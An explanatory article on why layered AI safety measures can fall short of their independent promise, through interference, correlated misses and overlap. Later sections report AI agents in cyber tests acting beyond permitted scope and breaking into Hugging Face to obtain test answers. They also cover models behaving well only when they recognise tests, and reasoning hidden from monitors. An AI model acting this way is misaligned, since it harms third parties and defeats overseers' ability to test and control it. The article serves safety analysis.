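# Anti-complementarity, correlated failure and substitution among AI safety measures

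## When safety measures add up and three ways they fall short

Two safety measures together can reduce a risk by less than one would expect from their separate records because of anti-complementarity, correlated failure or substitution. Anti-complementarity means that one measure makes another less effective. Correlated failure means that the measures tend to miss the same cases. Substitution means that a measure adds less once another is in place, because the other already provides much of the same protection.

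A safety measure is anything people adopt to reduce a risk. Measures for an artificial intelligence (AI) system include training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on its outputs, a monitor on its actions, a test before release, a legal rule, and more staff on the night shift. A layer is a measure in a set where any one working measure is enough to prevent the harm. Defence in depth means using several layers so that if some fail, the others can still prevent the harm.

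Nuclear engineers have developed the idea furthest. The classic statement is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which describes five levels. Conservative design prevents abnormal operation, and control systems correct the deviations that still occur. Engineered safety features handle the accidents the designers planned for. Accident management limits severe accidents, and an off-site emergency response reduces the effects of a release. If one level fails, the next comes into play. The group called the independence of the levels "a key element" of the scheme and warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Such an event is a common cause, meaning a single condition, component or assumption whose failure defeats several measures at once.

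AI developers have since adopted the same strategy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a shift from searching for one dependable technique to combining several fallible ones, and cites Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that appeal to defence in depth. The paper explains this strategy with the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

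### The independence baseline

Suppose safety measures A and B, each used alone, would miss 100 of the same 1,000 dangerous cases, meaning occasions on which harm will follow unless something stops it. Each measure then has a miss rate (the share of dangerous cases it fails to stop) of 10%. If both are used as layers and their misses are independent, B misses one in ten of the 100 cases that A lets through, so 10 cases get past both. The joint miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that every layer fails to stop, is 1%.

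That figure is the independence baseline, the product of the layers' individual miss rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. It shrinks fast as layers are added, which explains much of the appeal of layering. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with a probability of one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, the same as for one technique. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a billion, although each technique is equally reliable in both cases.

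People who recommend layers seldom do this calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) insists that having several layers does not make them independent.

In tests of real AI safeguards, the baseline closely predicted the combined miss rate of one pair of checks but greatly underestimated that of another. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on AI agents, programs that act through software tools and can, for example, delete a database. The test set contained 560 proposed actions labelled "block". A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. The product of the two rates is 1.4%, and together the two layers missed 1.3%, or 7 actions. Yang then paired two language-model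 judges that each missed 10.5%. The product predicts 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. Seven misses are too few to prove that the rules and the judge fail independently, and Yang claims only to have detected no link between them. No attacker adapted to the checks, so the figures give no assurance against someone who looks for actions that both layers miss.

### Sixty misses from two different causes

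Suppose the misses of A and B overlap more than the baseline assumed. Each still misses 100 cases, but both miss the same 60, so 60 get through instead of the 10 the baseline predicted.

Suppose instead that the misses stay independent but B raises A's miss rate from 10% to 60%, for instance by rewriting the text that A checks for warning signs. A then misses 600 of the 1,000 cases. B misses 10% of those, so again 60 get through.

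| Per 1,000 dangerous cases | A misses, with B in place | B misses, with A in place | Both miss | The pair prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 100 | 100 | 10 | 990 |
| Overlapping misses | 100 | 100 | 60 | 940 |
| B damages A | 600 | 100 | 60 | 940 |

Neither a count of harms nor a closer look at the 100 cases that B misses can distinguish the last two rows, because A misses 60 of those cases in both. The rows differ in the 900 cases that B stops. A misses 40 of these if the misses merely overlap, and 540 if B has damaged A. An operator who runs A only on the cases that B lets through never sees how A performs on those 900.

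A second measure can also prevent much less harm than it would alone, even when nothing has gone wrong. In the independent case, A and B would each prevent 900 harms alone, but together they prevent 990. B's marginal contribution, the further harm it prevents when added to the measures already in place, is therefore 90, because A already prevents the other 810 harms that B would. If B costs $900,000, that is $1,000 per harm prevented when B is used alone, but $10,000 when it is added to A.

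Yang found an extreme case. An add-on with rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But when the rule layer was combined with any three of the four judges, the add-on did not help it stop any more of the judges' leaks. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of cases on its own, yet it caught 9 of the judges' leaks, summed over the four possible sets of three judges. A buyer could not have predicted either result by comparing solo scores.

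### Formal definitions

Write a and b for the miss rates of A and B alone, a′ and b′ for their miss rates when both are in place, and J for the joint miss rate. The three terms then have exact meanings:

- Anti-complementarity: a measure's own miss rate is higher in the other's presence, so that a′ > a or b′ > b.
- Correlated failure: the misses have a positive covariance, J − a′b′ > 0. More cases get past both measures than chance would produce at the miss rates that the measures actually have in combination.
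- Substitution: the marginal contribution of a measure is smaller than its stand-alone effect. For B, in an arrangement of layers, this reads a − J < 1 − b.

In the row with overlapping misses, both miss rates stay at 0.1 and the covariance is 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05. In the row where B damages A, the covariance is 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0, and the only change is that a′ rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Because J = a′b′ + covariance always holds, an analyst can later use it to split a shortfall into its causes.

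Pharmacologists made a similar distinction long ago. *Drug Combinations* gives Bliss's formula for the joint effect of two drugs that act independently as E₁ + E₂(1 − E₁)(1 − r), where E₁ is the effect of the stronger drug, E₂ is the effect of the weaker one, and r is the correlation between a subject's susceptibility to one and to the other. If both effects are 0.9 and r = 0, the joint effect is 0.99, the independence baseline. If r = 1, it is 0.9, and the second drug adds nothing. The overlap of 60 cases corresponds to r of about 0.56 and a joint effect of 0.94. Neither drug alters what the other does in any of these cases, so the loss comes from correlation alone.

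Anti-complementarity and correlated failure concern departures from the independence baseline, whereas substitution concerns the gap between what a measure stops alone and what it adds to another measure. If the miss rates stay unchanged, that gap equals the share of cases that both measures stop, 1 − a − b + J, so substitution occurs whenever both would stop even one of the same cases. Two good measures cannot avoid this overlap. A and B each stop 900 of the same 1,000 cases, so both must stop at least 800 of them, and B can add at most 100 even if no case gets past both.

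A pair of measures can interfere, overlap and duplicate work at the same time. The first two quantities can also have the opposite sign. One measure may improve another, or two measures may miss the same case less often than chance would predict, and in either case the pair can beat the baseline.

### Additive and ratio scales

Whether two effects add up depends on the scale used to measure them. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes the two scales epidemiologists usually use. Let p₀₀ be the risk with neither factor present, p₁₀ the risk with only the first, p₀₁ the risk with only the second, and p₁₁ the risk with both. The factors do not interact on the additive scale if p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 0, or on the ratio scale if p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁) = 1.

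If A and B are independent layers, the risk is 1 with neither, 0.1 with either alone and 0.01 with both. The ratio is 1, so the pair shows no interaction on the ratio scale, which is the scale that uses independence as its baseline. The additive measure is 0.81, which corresponds to the 810 cases in 1,000 that A and B would each stop, and this overlap is why they count as substitutes on the additive scale. It is therefore true both that B works as well as ever, since it still removes 90% of whatever risk remains, and that it has lost nine tenths of its value, since it lowers risk by 0.9 alone but by only 0.09 once A is in place.

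VanderWeele and Knol explain that any two factors that both have an effect must interact on at least one of the two scales. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, make the same point about trials that compare four groups of patients given neither treatment, A only, B only, or both. Reporting only that two measures "interact" therefore gives very little information.

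VanderWeele and Knol recommend using absolute numbers to make decisions. In data on lung cancer, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Asbestos exposure was associated with about 36 extra cases per 1,000 smokers and 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first saves more lives. Ratios would favor helping non-smokers first, because asbestos multiplied their risk by about six and that of smokers by a little under five. Someone with a fixed budget for safety measures faces the same kind of choice and should count harms prevented. Neither ratios nor absolute differences show why two effects combine as they do, according to the reporting guidance in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*.

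*Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015) lists several benchmarks for a combined effect, including the effect of the best single drug, the effect expected if the drugs act independently, and the sum of their effects. For drugs with effects of 30% and 20%, these are 30%, 44% and 50%. For A and B, which each prevent 900 of 1,000 cases, they are 900, 990 and 1,800 cases prevented. The sum exceeds the total number of cases, so addition is useless for strong measures, though it is a tolerable approximation for weak ones.

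Adding the separate effects of two measures gives their exact combined effect when no case would be prevented by both. Road engineering shows how easily people confuse that condition with independence. Engineers use a crash modification factor (CMF), the share of crashes that remains after a treatment. Gross and Hamidi (2011), in *Investigation of Existing and Alternative Methods for Combining Multiple CMFs*, cite a 2003 survey in which ten US states multiplied the factors and South Carolina counted only the most effective treatment. They warn that multiplication can overstate the benefit when two treatments, such as road lighting and reflective markings, address the same night-time crashes. The US Federal Highway Administration gives a similar caution and repeats a recommendation to multiply no more than three factors.

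The caution is sensible, but the usual test for independence, whether the treatments target different types of crash, confuses independence with having separate targets. Imagine 1,000 crashes, half by day and half by night. One treatment prevents 100 night crashes and the other prevents 100 day crashes. Together they prevent 200, but multiplying the factors (0.9 × 0.9) predicts only 190. The effects add because the treatments target different crashes. Multiplying is correct when the measures are independent, and two measures that address the same cases can be independent, as A and B are.

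The evidence from roads also shows that the combined effect of several measures reveals little about its cause. Elvik and Hoye (2022) give an example of three measures that, used alone, would leave 90%, 80% and 70% of accidents. If their effects are independent, the three together cut accidents by 49.6%. If the strongest measure weakens the others, as a rival model assumes, the cut is 38.1%. *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects* compared the two models with the few available evaluations and found the evaluations consistent with both, though a programme in the Australian state of Victoria pointed to weaker effects in combination. Even if the evidence clearly favoured the rival model, it would not show whether the strongest measure had made the others less effective or all three had failed to prevent the same accidents.

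### When every measure has to work

In the cases so far, one working measure has been enough to prevent the harm. In many safety arrangements, though, several measures have to work together. A burglar alarm is useful only if guards respond to it, and the guards need the alarm to know when to respond. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, makes this point about the barriers around a nuclear site. The barriers detect or delay an intruder, and both functions need a response, so the barriers are not independent layers even though there are several.

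In an all-needed arrangement, where every measure must work to prevent harm, overlapping failures reduce the total harm, whereas they increase it in a set of layers, where one working measure is enough. Suppose A detects 900 of 1,000 dangerous cases and B responds properly in 900. If their failures are independent, both work in 810 cases and the other 190 end in harm. That is more than the 100 failures of either component alone, but it is normal for this arrangement. If A and B fail together in 60 cases, only 140 cases end in harm.

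A single layer can hide such a chain. One of Yang's judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, referring them to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of any judge, if a referral counts as a stop, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. The right figure depends on whether a human reviewer exists and acts in time, and Yang had no data on that.

### A bound on the joint miss rate

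Suppose that any one layer suffices and that combination leaves each layer's miss rate unchanged. Then the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lowest single miss rate:

J ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Any case that every layer misses is also missed by the best layer, so the layers together miss no more cases than the best layer does alone. Yang states the same inequality and adds that equality holds when every other layer also misses all the cases that the most accurate layer misses.

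The proof assumes nothing about correlation. Correlated failure and substitution can reduce the value of an extra layer to zero, but not below it. If a set of layers misses more cases than its best layer would alone, some layer's miss rate must have risen, which is anti-complementarity. In particular, the best layer must have become worse, because J cannot exceed a′, so if J is above a, a′ must be too. Suppose A and B each miss 10% of 1,000 cases alone. If more than 100 cases get past the pair, both layers must have become worse. For example, if both miss rates rose to 40% and the misses were independent, 160 cases would get through.

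A pair can stay within the bound even when one measure badly damages the other. In the row of the table where B damages A, A's miss rate rises sixfold, but the pair still lets through only 60 cases, fewer than either measure alone.

An apparent breach of the bound can have other explanations. The pair and the single layer must face the same cases, because a layer's miss rate can vary widely between collections. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections and 52.9% in another, with no attacker and no change of partner. A small excess in a small sample may also be chance. The bound does not cover systems that decide by majority vote, which can do worse than one of their own versions because a single correct version can be outvoted.

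False alarms follow the opposite rule, because either layer can raise the alarm on its own. If A and B each wrongly stop 100 of 1,000 harmless cases, the pair stops 190 when the errors are independent, 100 when they fall on the same cases and 200 when they never overlap. As long as each layer's own false-alarm rate stays the same, the pair's rate is at least as high as that of the worse layer. The inequality also leaves out money, delay and staff time, so a second layer that reduces misses from 100 to 99 satisfies it however much of these it uses.

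## How one technical measure disables another

One technical measure can raise another's miss rate by overwriting changes the other made to a model, removing a weakness the other uses, or hiding behaviour the other relies on observing. The two measures often guard against different harms, such as theft of a model and leaks of its training data. The definition of anti-complementarity still covers such a pair, but the bound for layers does not, because the two measures never apply to the same cases and so have no joint miss rate.

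### Overwriting an earlier change

An AI model stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights. Developers change the same weights to make a model refuse dangerous requests, forget a dangerous subject or run on cheaper hardware. They usually make these changes one after another, and unless they take special care, a later change can damage the result of an earlier one.

Suppose a correction raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.54, and engineers then shrink the model by rounding every weight to the nearest tenth. The weight goes back to 0.5 and the correction disappears. If they round first and correct afterwards, the correction survives, unless they round again.

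The effects of unlearning (training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model) can disappear in a similar way. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to fragile "suppressors", parts of the model that learn to block the knowledge without erasing it. The small model Qwen2.5-3B refused 79.6% of harmful requests after unlearning by one common method, but only 57.7% after further training on harmless data. A later safety measure that retrains the model could have the same effect, although the harmless training here was not itself a safety measure.

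*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) is the widest test of such sequences. The researchers tried 417 combinations of knowledge editing (correcting facts), unlearning, and compression (making a model cheaper to run). Compression is not a safety measure, but nearly every deployed model is compressed. They applied each pair in both orders, mostly to Llama-3 8B. They tested edits in ten batches of 50 facts, and unlearning with 3,260 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

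They defined two measures of how well a pair combines. Order-free error is one minus the score in the better order, and order sensitivity is the difference between the two orders' scores. If an edit succeeds 90% of the time in one order and 60% in the other, the order-free error is 0.1 and the order sensitivity is 0.3. Neither number isolates interference, because an editing method that succeeds 90% of the time on its own would also have an error of 0.1. Detecting anti-complementarity also requires the score from before the second step.

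Compression damaged both editing and unlearning. Edits decayed steadily as pruning deleted more of the weights. When weights were stored in fewer than their original 16 bits, the steepest losses came between 4 and 2 bits. Order mattered in most cases, but no single order was best. Pruning generally did less damage when it came before editing. Of two methods that reduce precision, AWQ also worked better before editing, but GPTQ worked better after it. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had to compress most models again after changing them, so even the "compress first" sequences usually ended with compression. Applying the safety measure last is therefore not a reliable rule.

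*Defenses at Odds* (2026) examines sequences in which both steps are defences. In one, researchers trained models for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then applied an unlearning method called NPO. After the unlearning, the risk that the safety training had targeted rose from 0.467 to 0.510 on one Llama model but fell from 0.529 to 0.409 on another. A second unlearning method, RMU, also raised the risk on the first model and lowered it on the second, so testing either sequence on only one model would have led an engineer to the wrong conclusion about the other.

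A general test of ability would not have revealed the damage. Most combinations in *Defenses at Odds* scored within a few percentage points of the undefended model on a standard general-knowledge exam, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that such scores poorly predict whether two interventions combine well. Because the damage can be specific to the earlier protection, a developer has to repeat that protection's own test after each later step.

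*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) reports 166 tests, across 32 defended language models, of whether a defence against one risk changed the model's exposure to another. Exposure changed to a statistically significant degree in 77.1% of the tests, and most of the changes were for the worse. In seven cases the researchers looked for a mechanism and found neurons that affected the two risks in opposite directions, so adjusting them to reduce one risk increased the other. Such a side effect is anti-complementarity only if another measure guards against the affected risk and begins to miss more.

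### Removing a weakness that another measure uses

Some protections depend on a flaw that other protections are designed to remove. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from planted training examples, that makes a model give a fixed answer when a certain pattern appears. Attackers plant backdoors to cause errors, but an owner can also plant one to prove that a model is theirs, which is called a backdoor watermark. The owner trains the model on, say, 100 unusual images with arbitrary labels. If a suspect model gives those images the same labels, it is probably a copy.

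Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a trained model about any single training example. The usual method caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. A backdoor watermark works only if the model memorises a few unusual examples, which the cap and the noise make difficult.

Adversarial training protects a model against images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. Developers train the model on such images with the correct labels. Adversarial training should interfere with a watermark known as radioactive data, which shows whether someone has trained a model on a particular dataset. The dataset's owner makes faint changes to some images and later checks whether a suspect model handles the changed versions better than the originals. Because those changes resemble an attacker's, the marked images no longer stand out once adversarial training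 has altered every image.

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested these predictions on more than 1,000 image classifiers. They paired both differential privacy and adversarial training, separately, with each of three ways to prove ownership: backdoor watermarks, radioactive data, and dataset inference, which looks for traces of the owner's training data in a suspect model. They trained ten models for each pair on each of three standard image collections. A pair counted as a conflict if ordinary accuracy or accuracy on attacked images fell by more than 10 percentage points, watermark accuracy fell by more than 30 points, or the radioactive signal fell below 0.01.

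| Pair | What the score measures | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark with differential privacy | Watermark accuracy | 0.97 → 0.36 | 0.99 → 0.30 | 0.97 → 0.12 |
| Backdoor watermark with adversarial training | Watermark accuracy | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Backdoor watermark with adversarial training | Accuracy on attacked images | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.65 |
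| Radioactive data with differential privacy | Radioactive signal | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 |
| Radioactive data with adversarial training | Radioactive signal | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 |

*Each cell gives the score of the measure alone, then its score in the pair.*

Three of the six pairs conflicted. Differential privacy weakened the backdoor watermark, and adversarial training eliminated the radioactive signal, both as predicted. Differential privacy only reduced the radioactive signal, possibly because the many marked images all push the model in the same direction, so the signal doesn't depend on any one image. Dataset inference worked as well as before in both its pairs.

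In the third conflict, the backdoor watermark survived adversarial training but unexpectedly made the training less effective. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacked images that the model misclassified rose from 18% to 35%. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the watermark's arbitrarily labelled images make it easier for an attacker to find a small change that leads to a wrong answer.

Szyller and Asokan describe the watermark's performance under differential privacy as destroyed, but this is accurate only for CIFAR-10. An unmarked model that guesses among ten classes matches about 10 of 100 watermark labels on average, and it matches 12 or more about 30% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 score of 0.12 is not evidence of ownership. The MNIST model matched 36, and under the binomial formula that Szyller and Asokan give for verifying ownership, the chance of an unmarked model matching that many is below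 one in ten billion. Its owner would still have strong evidence, though with less margin if a thief damaged the watermark further. Differential privacy alone had also cut the CIFAR-10 models' ordinary accuracy from 92% to 38%, so they were poor models even without the watermark.

Szyller and Asokan then looked for ways to avoid the conflicts. Weaker settings either changed little or gave up too much of one protection. For the watermark and differential privacy, it worked better to apply the privacy limits only to the main training data and train on the watermark images without them. Watermark accuracy recovered to 0.97, 0.99 and 0.67 on the three collections. It is unclear whether such a model still counts as private, because the privacy limits did not cover all of its training. The same approach did little for the conflicts with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images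 rose only from 0.65 to 0.69, and the radioactive signal from 0.003 to 0.004.

### Predicting conflicts with DEF\Con

Testing every pair of measures is expensive, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, developed DEF\Con, a short procedure for predicting which pairs will clash. It rests on two causes of conflict: a later defence overrides an earlier one's changes, or it removes a risk that the earlier one uses. The procedure distinguishes defences that developers apply before training, by changing the data, from those they apply during training or afterwards. For a defence D₁ followed by a defence D₂, a developer answers up to four questions:

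1. Do both belong to the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does D₂ change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, the pair conflicts, because D₂ will override D₁. If D₂ changes only some records or predictions, or nothing at all, the pair is compatible.
3. Does D₁ make use of a risk, such as a backdoor? If not, the pair is compatible.
4. Does D₂ protect against that risk, on purpose or as a side effect? If so, the pair conflicts. If not, it is compatible.

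A developer might add a backdoor watermark to a model, then use fine-tuning, or brief further training, on clean data to remove backdoors. The watermark goes into the data before training and the fine-tuning belongs to the training stage, so the developer moves to question 3. The watermark relies on a backdoor, which the fine-tuning is meant to remove, so the developer predicts a conflict. Duddu and colleagues marked a tenth of the Fashion-MNIST training images with a small white patch. Fine-tuning reduced watermark accuracy from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the same as for a model with no watermark.

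Adversarial training can be followed by watermarking the model's answers. The owner deliberately changes 0.2% of the predictions that the model returns, so that a copy trained on those predictions inherits the mark. The two measures act at different stages, and adversarial training does not work by exploiting a risk, so the procedure predicts that they are compatible. In the Fashion-MNIST test, copies still reproduced the watermark 100% of the time, and accuracy on attacked images was 80%, compared with 77% for adversarial training alone.

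Duddu and colleagues compared DEF\Con with a naive rule under which two defences are compatible if and only if they belong to different stages. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs.

| Pairs tested | Method | Compatible pairs identified | Conflicts identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from earlier research | DEF\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
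| 8 from earlier research | Naive rule | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 30 new pairs | DEF\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new pairs | Naive rule | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

After the researchers adjusted the settings of the conflicting defences, one of the eight conflicts disappeared and DEF\Con's score on the new pairs rose to 86%.

These results are less impressive than they look. Answering "compatible" every time would score 50%, so the naive rule is worse than no rule. Duddu and colleagues also used earlier research to refine the procedure, so the 90% score does not come from an independent test. On the new pairs, all five conflicts that DEF\Con identified involved a backdoor watermark followed by a step that removes backdoors. In the watermark example above, the owner's mark and the attacker's backdoor were the same white patch, so a step that removed one was very likely to remove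 the other too.

The evaluation also provides almost no evidence about overwriting. None of the 38 pairs led to a "conflict" answer at question 2, and the researchers left out ten pairs in which both defences belong to the training stage, where the procedure does predict overwriting. One of the conflicts that DEF\Con missed may well be overwriting between stages. Pruning an adversarially trained model to remove backdoors cut accuracy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images from 77% to 46%, and on a collection of faces from 37% to zero. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the pruning deleted weights that the adversarial training had relied on. DEF\Con predicted that the two defences were compatible because it tests for overwriting only within a single stage.

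A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how large the loss is or which measure it affects. DEF\Con correctly predicts that backdoor watermarks and adversarial training conflict, but its explanation is that the training suppresses the watermark. Szyller and Asokan's measurements show that the watermark instead weakens the model's resistance to attack, so a developer who relied on DEF\Con's explanation would worry about the watermark and fail to recheck that resistance. Two defences can also be rated "compatible" when one already provides the other's protection, so combining them may add little. All 38 results come from conventional models, mostly image classifiers, so the scores may not carry over to language models, whose developers often apply several rounds of training to the same weights.

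### Tests that need safeguards switched off

A safeguard can also hide the dangerous abilities that a safety test is meant to measure. Governments and developers test whether a model could carry out serious cyberattacks. Suppose a model can complete 40 of 100 attack tasks and a filter blocks 30 of those 40. Testers see only 10 successes with the filter on. Turning it off reveals all 40, but the filter then blocks nothing during the test. Testing with the filter on is still useful for estimating what an ordinary customer could do, but it does not show what someone could do after getting around the filter.

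The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accepted this trade-off in July 2026. It ran seven models through cyber challenges on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous cyber activity) off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, some aimed at real people and organisations. These actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

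The missing classifiers were only one of several possible causes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet. It is therefore unclear how many of the 19 actions the classifiers would have prevented.

AISI had to disable the classifiers to measure what the models could do, but it had less reason to leave out other protections. It allowed internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and to let the agents download tools. Narrower access would have been enough for the downloads, though it would have made the test less realistic. The test did not require AISI to do without live monitoring, because a monitor that intervenes only to stop a run when the agent leaves the permitted scope does not change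 the results of the other runs. AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls.

A more serious incident at OpenAI earlier that month shows that isolation may not make up for missing safeguards. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, both set to refuse fewer cyber requests than usual (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike AISI, it had not given the agents direct access to the internet. They got out anyway and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, these models lacked the cyber safeguards, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and auto-review systems (which check what an agent does) that customers'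 versions have.

CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness, the software through which a model acts. If the figure is right, the missing protections are very important, but it is OpenAI's own figure, and "can" suggests the best case. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the harness together, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the drop.

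OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on some of the recorded runs and reports that the system would have flagged them. Switching it on during the test might still not have solved the problem, because the agent in a cyber test is supposed to attack something, and a reviewer designed for ordinary customers might flag the permitted attacks too. A useful monitor for such a test has to distinguish attacks on the practice target from attacks on anyone else. OpenAI plans to alert staff within 30 minutes when monitoring detects a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it.

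## How models and people adapt to one measure and weaken another

One safety measure can also weaken another indirectly, by changing the behaviour of the model or staff that the second measure depends on. Safety training may make a later test of the same model less reliable, and hiring more guards may make each guard less watchful. In such cases, miss rates rise because the model or the guards have adapted, even though the test and the guards' orders are unchanged.

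### Better signals without better behaviour

Tests and monitors depend on signals, such as a model's answers to test questions or the reasoning it writes before acting. A signal is informative only while it tracks the behaviour people care about. Training strengthens whatever earns a good score, so a model can improve its score by behaving well either everywhere or only when tested.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks, both in tests and in ordinary use. After safety training it cheats on 5% of tasks in ordinary use, but it now recognises 80% of tests and never cheats in those. It still cheats on 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise, so testers find cheating in only 1% of all tests. They would see a tenfold reduction, although the training has only halved cheating in ordinary use.

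The error does the most damage when a developer uses the test to decide what to release. Suppose 20 of every 100 candidate models are dangerous and the test misses 10% of those, so 2 dangerous models are released. Safety training then cuts the number of dangerous candidates to 10. If the test still misses 10%, only 1 is released. But if the training has also made the remaining dangerous models better at passing, so that the test misses 20%, 2 are released, the same number as without the training. If the test misses 60%, 6 are released, three times as many as without the training.

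Monitors that read a model's reasoning have the same problem. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers have another model check those steps for signs of misconduct. If an automated grader also scores the steps during training and penalises any mention of a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the text. Leaving it out hides the plan from the monitor, which is a reason not to grade the chain of thought during training.

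### Anti-scheming training and awareness of tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, all unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

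After the training, the models also referred more often in their reasoning to being tested, a sign of evaluation awareness. To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being evaluated, and generally became rarer when they strengthened such passages. They concluded that awareness might explain part of the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that awareness affects the test score, but it does not establish how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% would carry over to ordinary use.

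The same study found that during a training run meant only to make o3 more capable, the share of cases in which its reasoning voiced evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. That rise makes safety tests less reliable, but it is not anti-complementarity, because no safety measure caused it. It also complicates the study's main result, because more training of any kind might have increased awareness. Comparing models before and after anti-scheming training therefore cannot show that the safety content was responsible. A fairer comparison would include a model that had received the same amount of training on unrelated tasks.

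Evaluation awareness can start even earlier. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models and trained simple detectors, called linear probes, on each model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from an ordinary conversation, the best probe for each model would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the distinction was present before any training on how to respond to users. It became clearer when developers trained the models on example answers, and changed little after that. However, test prompts and ordinary conversation also differ in subject and style, so the probes may be detecting those differences rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

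The models seldom put this distinction into words. On an honesty test, a judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the probe's scores barely predicted which outputs would show it. Researchers who count only explicit remarks about being tested may therefore miss much of the awareness that matters. When Heidari and colleagues pushed some of the models' internal activity towards the "test" side, such remarks became more common, so the internal distinction can influence what a model writes.

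### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with evidence that it behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. In a simulation described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each model continued 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged severe misconduct, such as deleting data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%.

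OpenAI then compared only the tasks in which neither model had voiced awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags. This is evidence that awareness does not explain the whole improvement, but it cannot rule out awareness that the models did not voice, which Heidari and colleagues' findings suggest may be common.

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this awareness and the short test period, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

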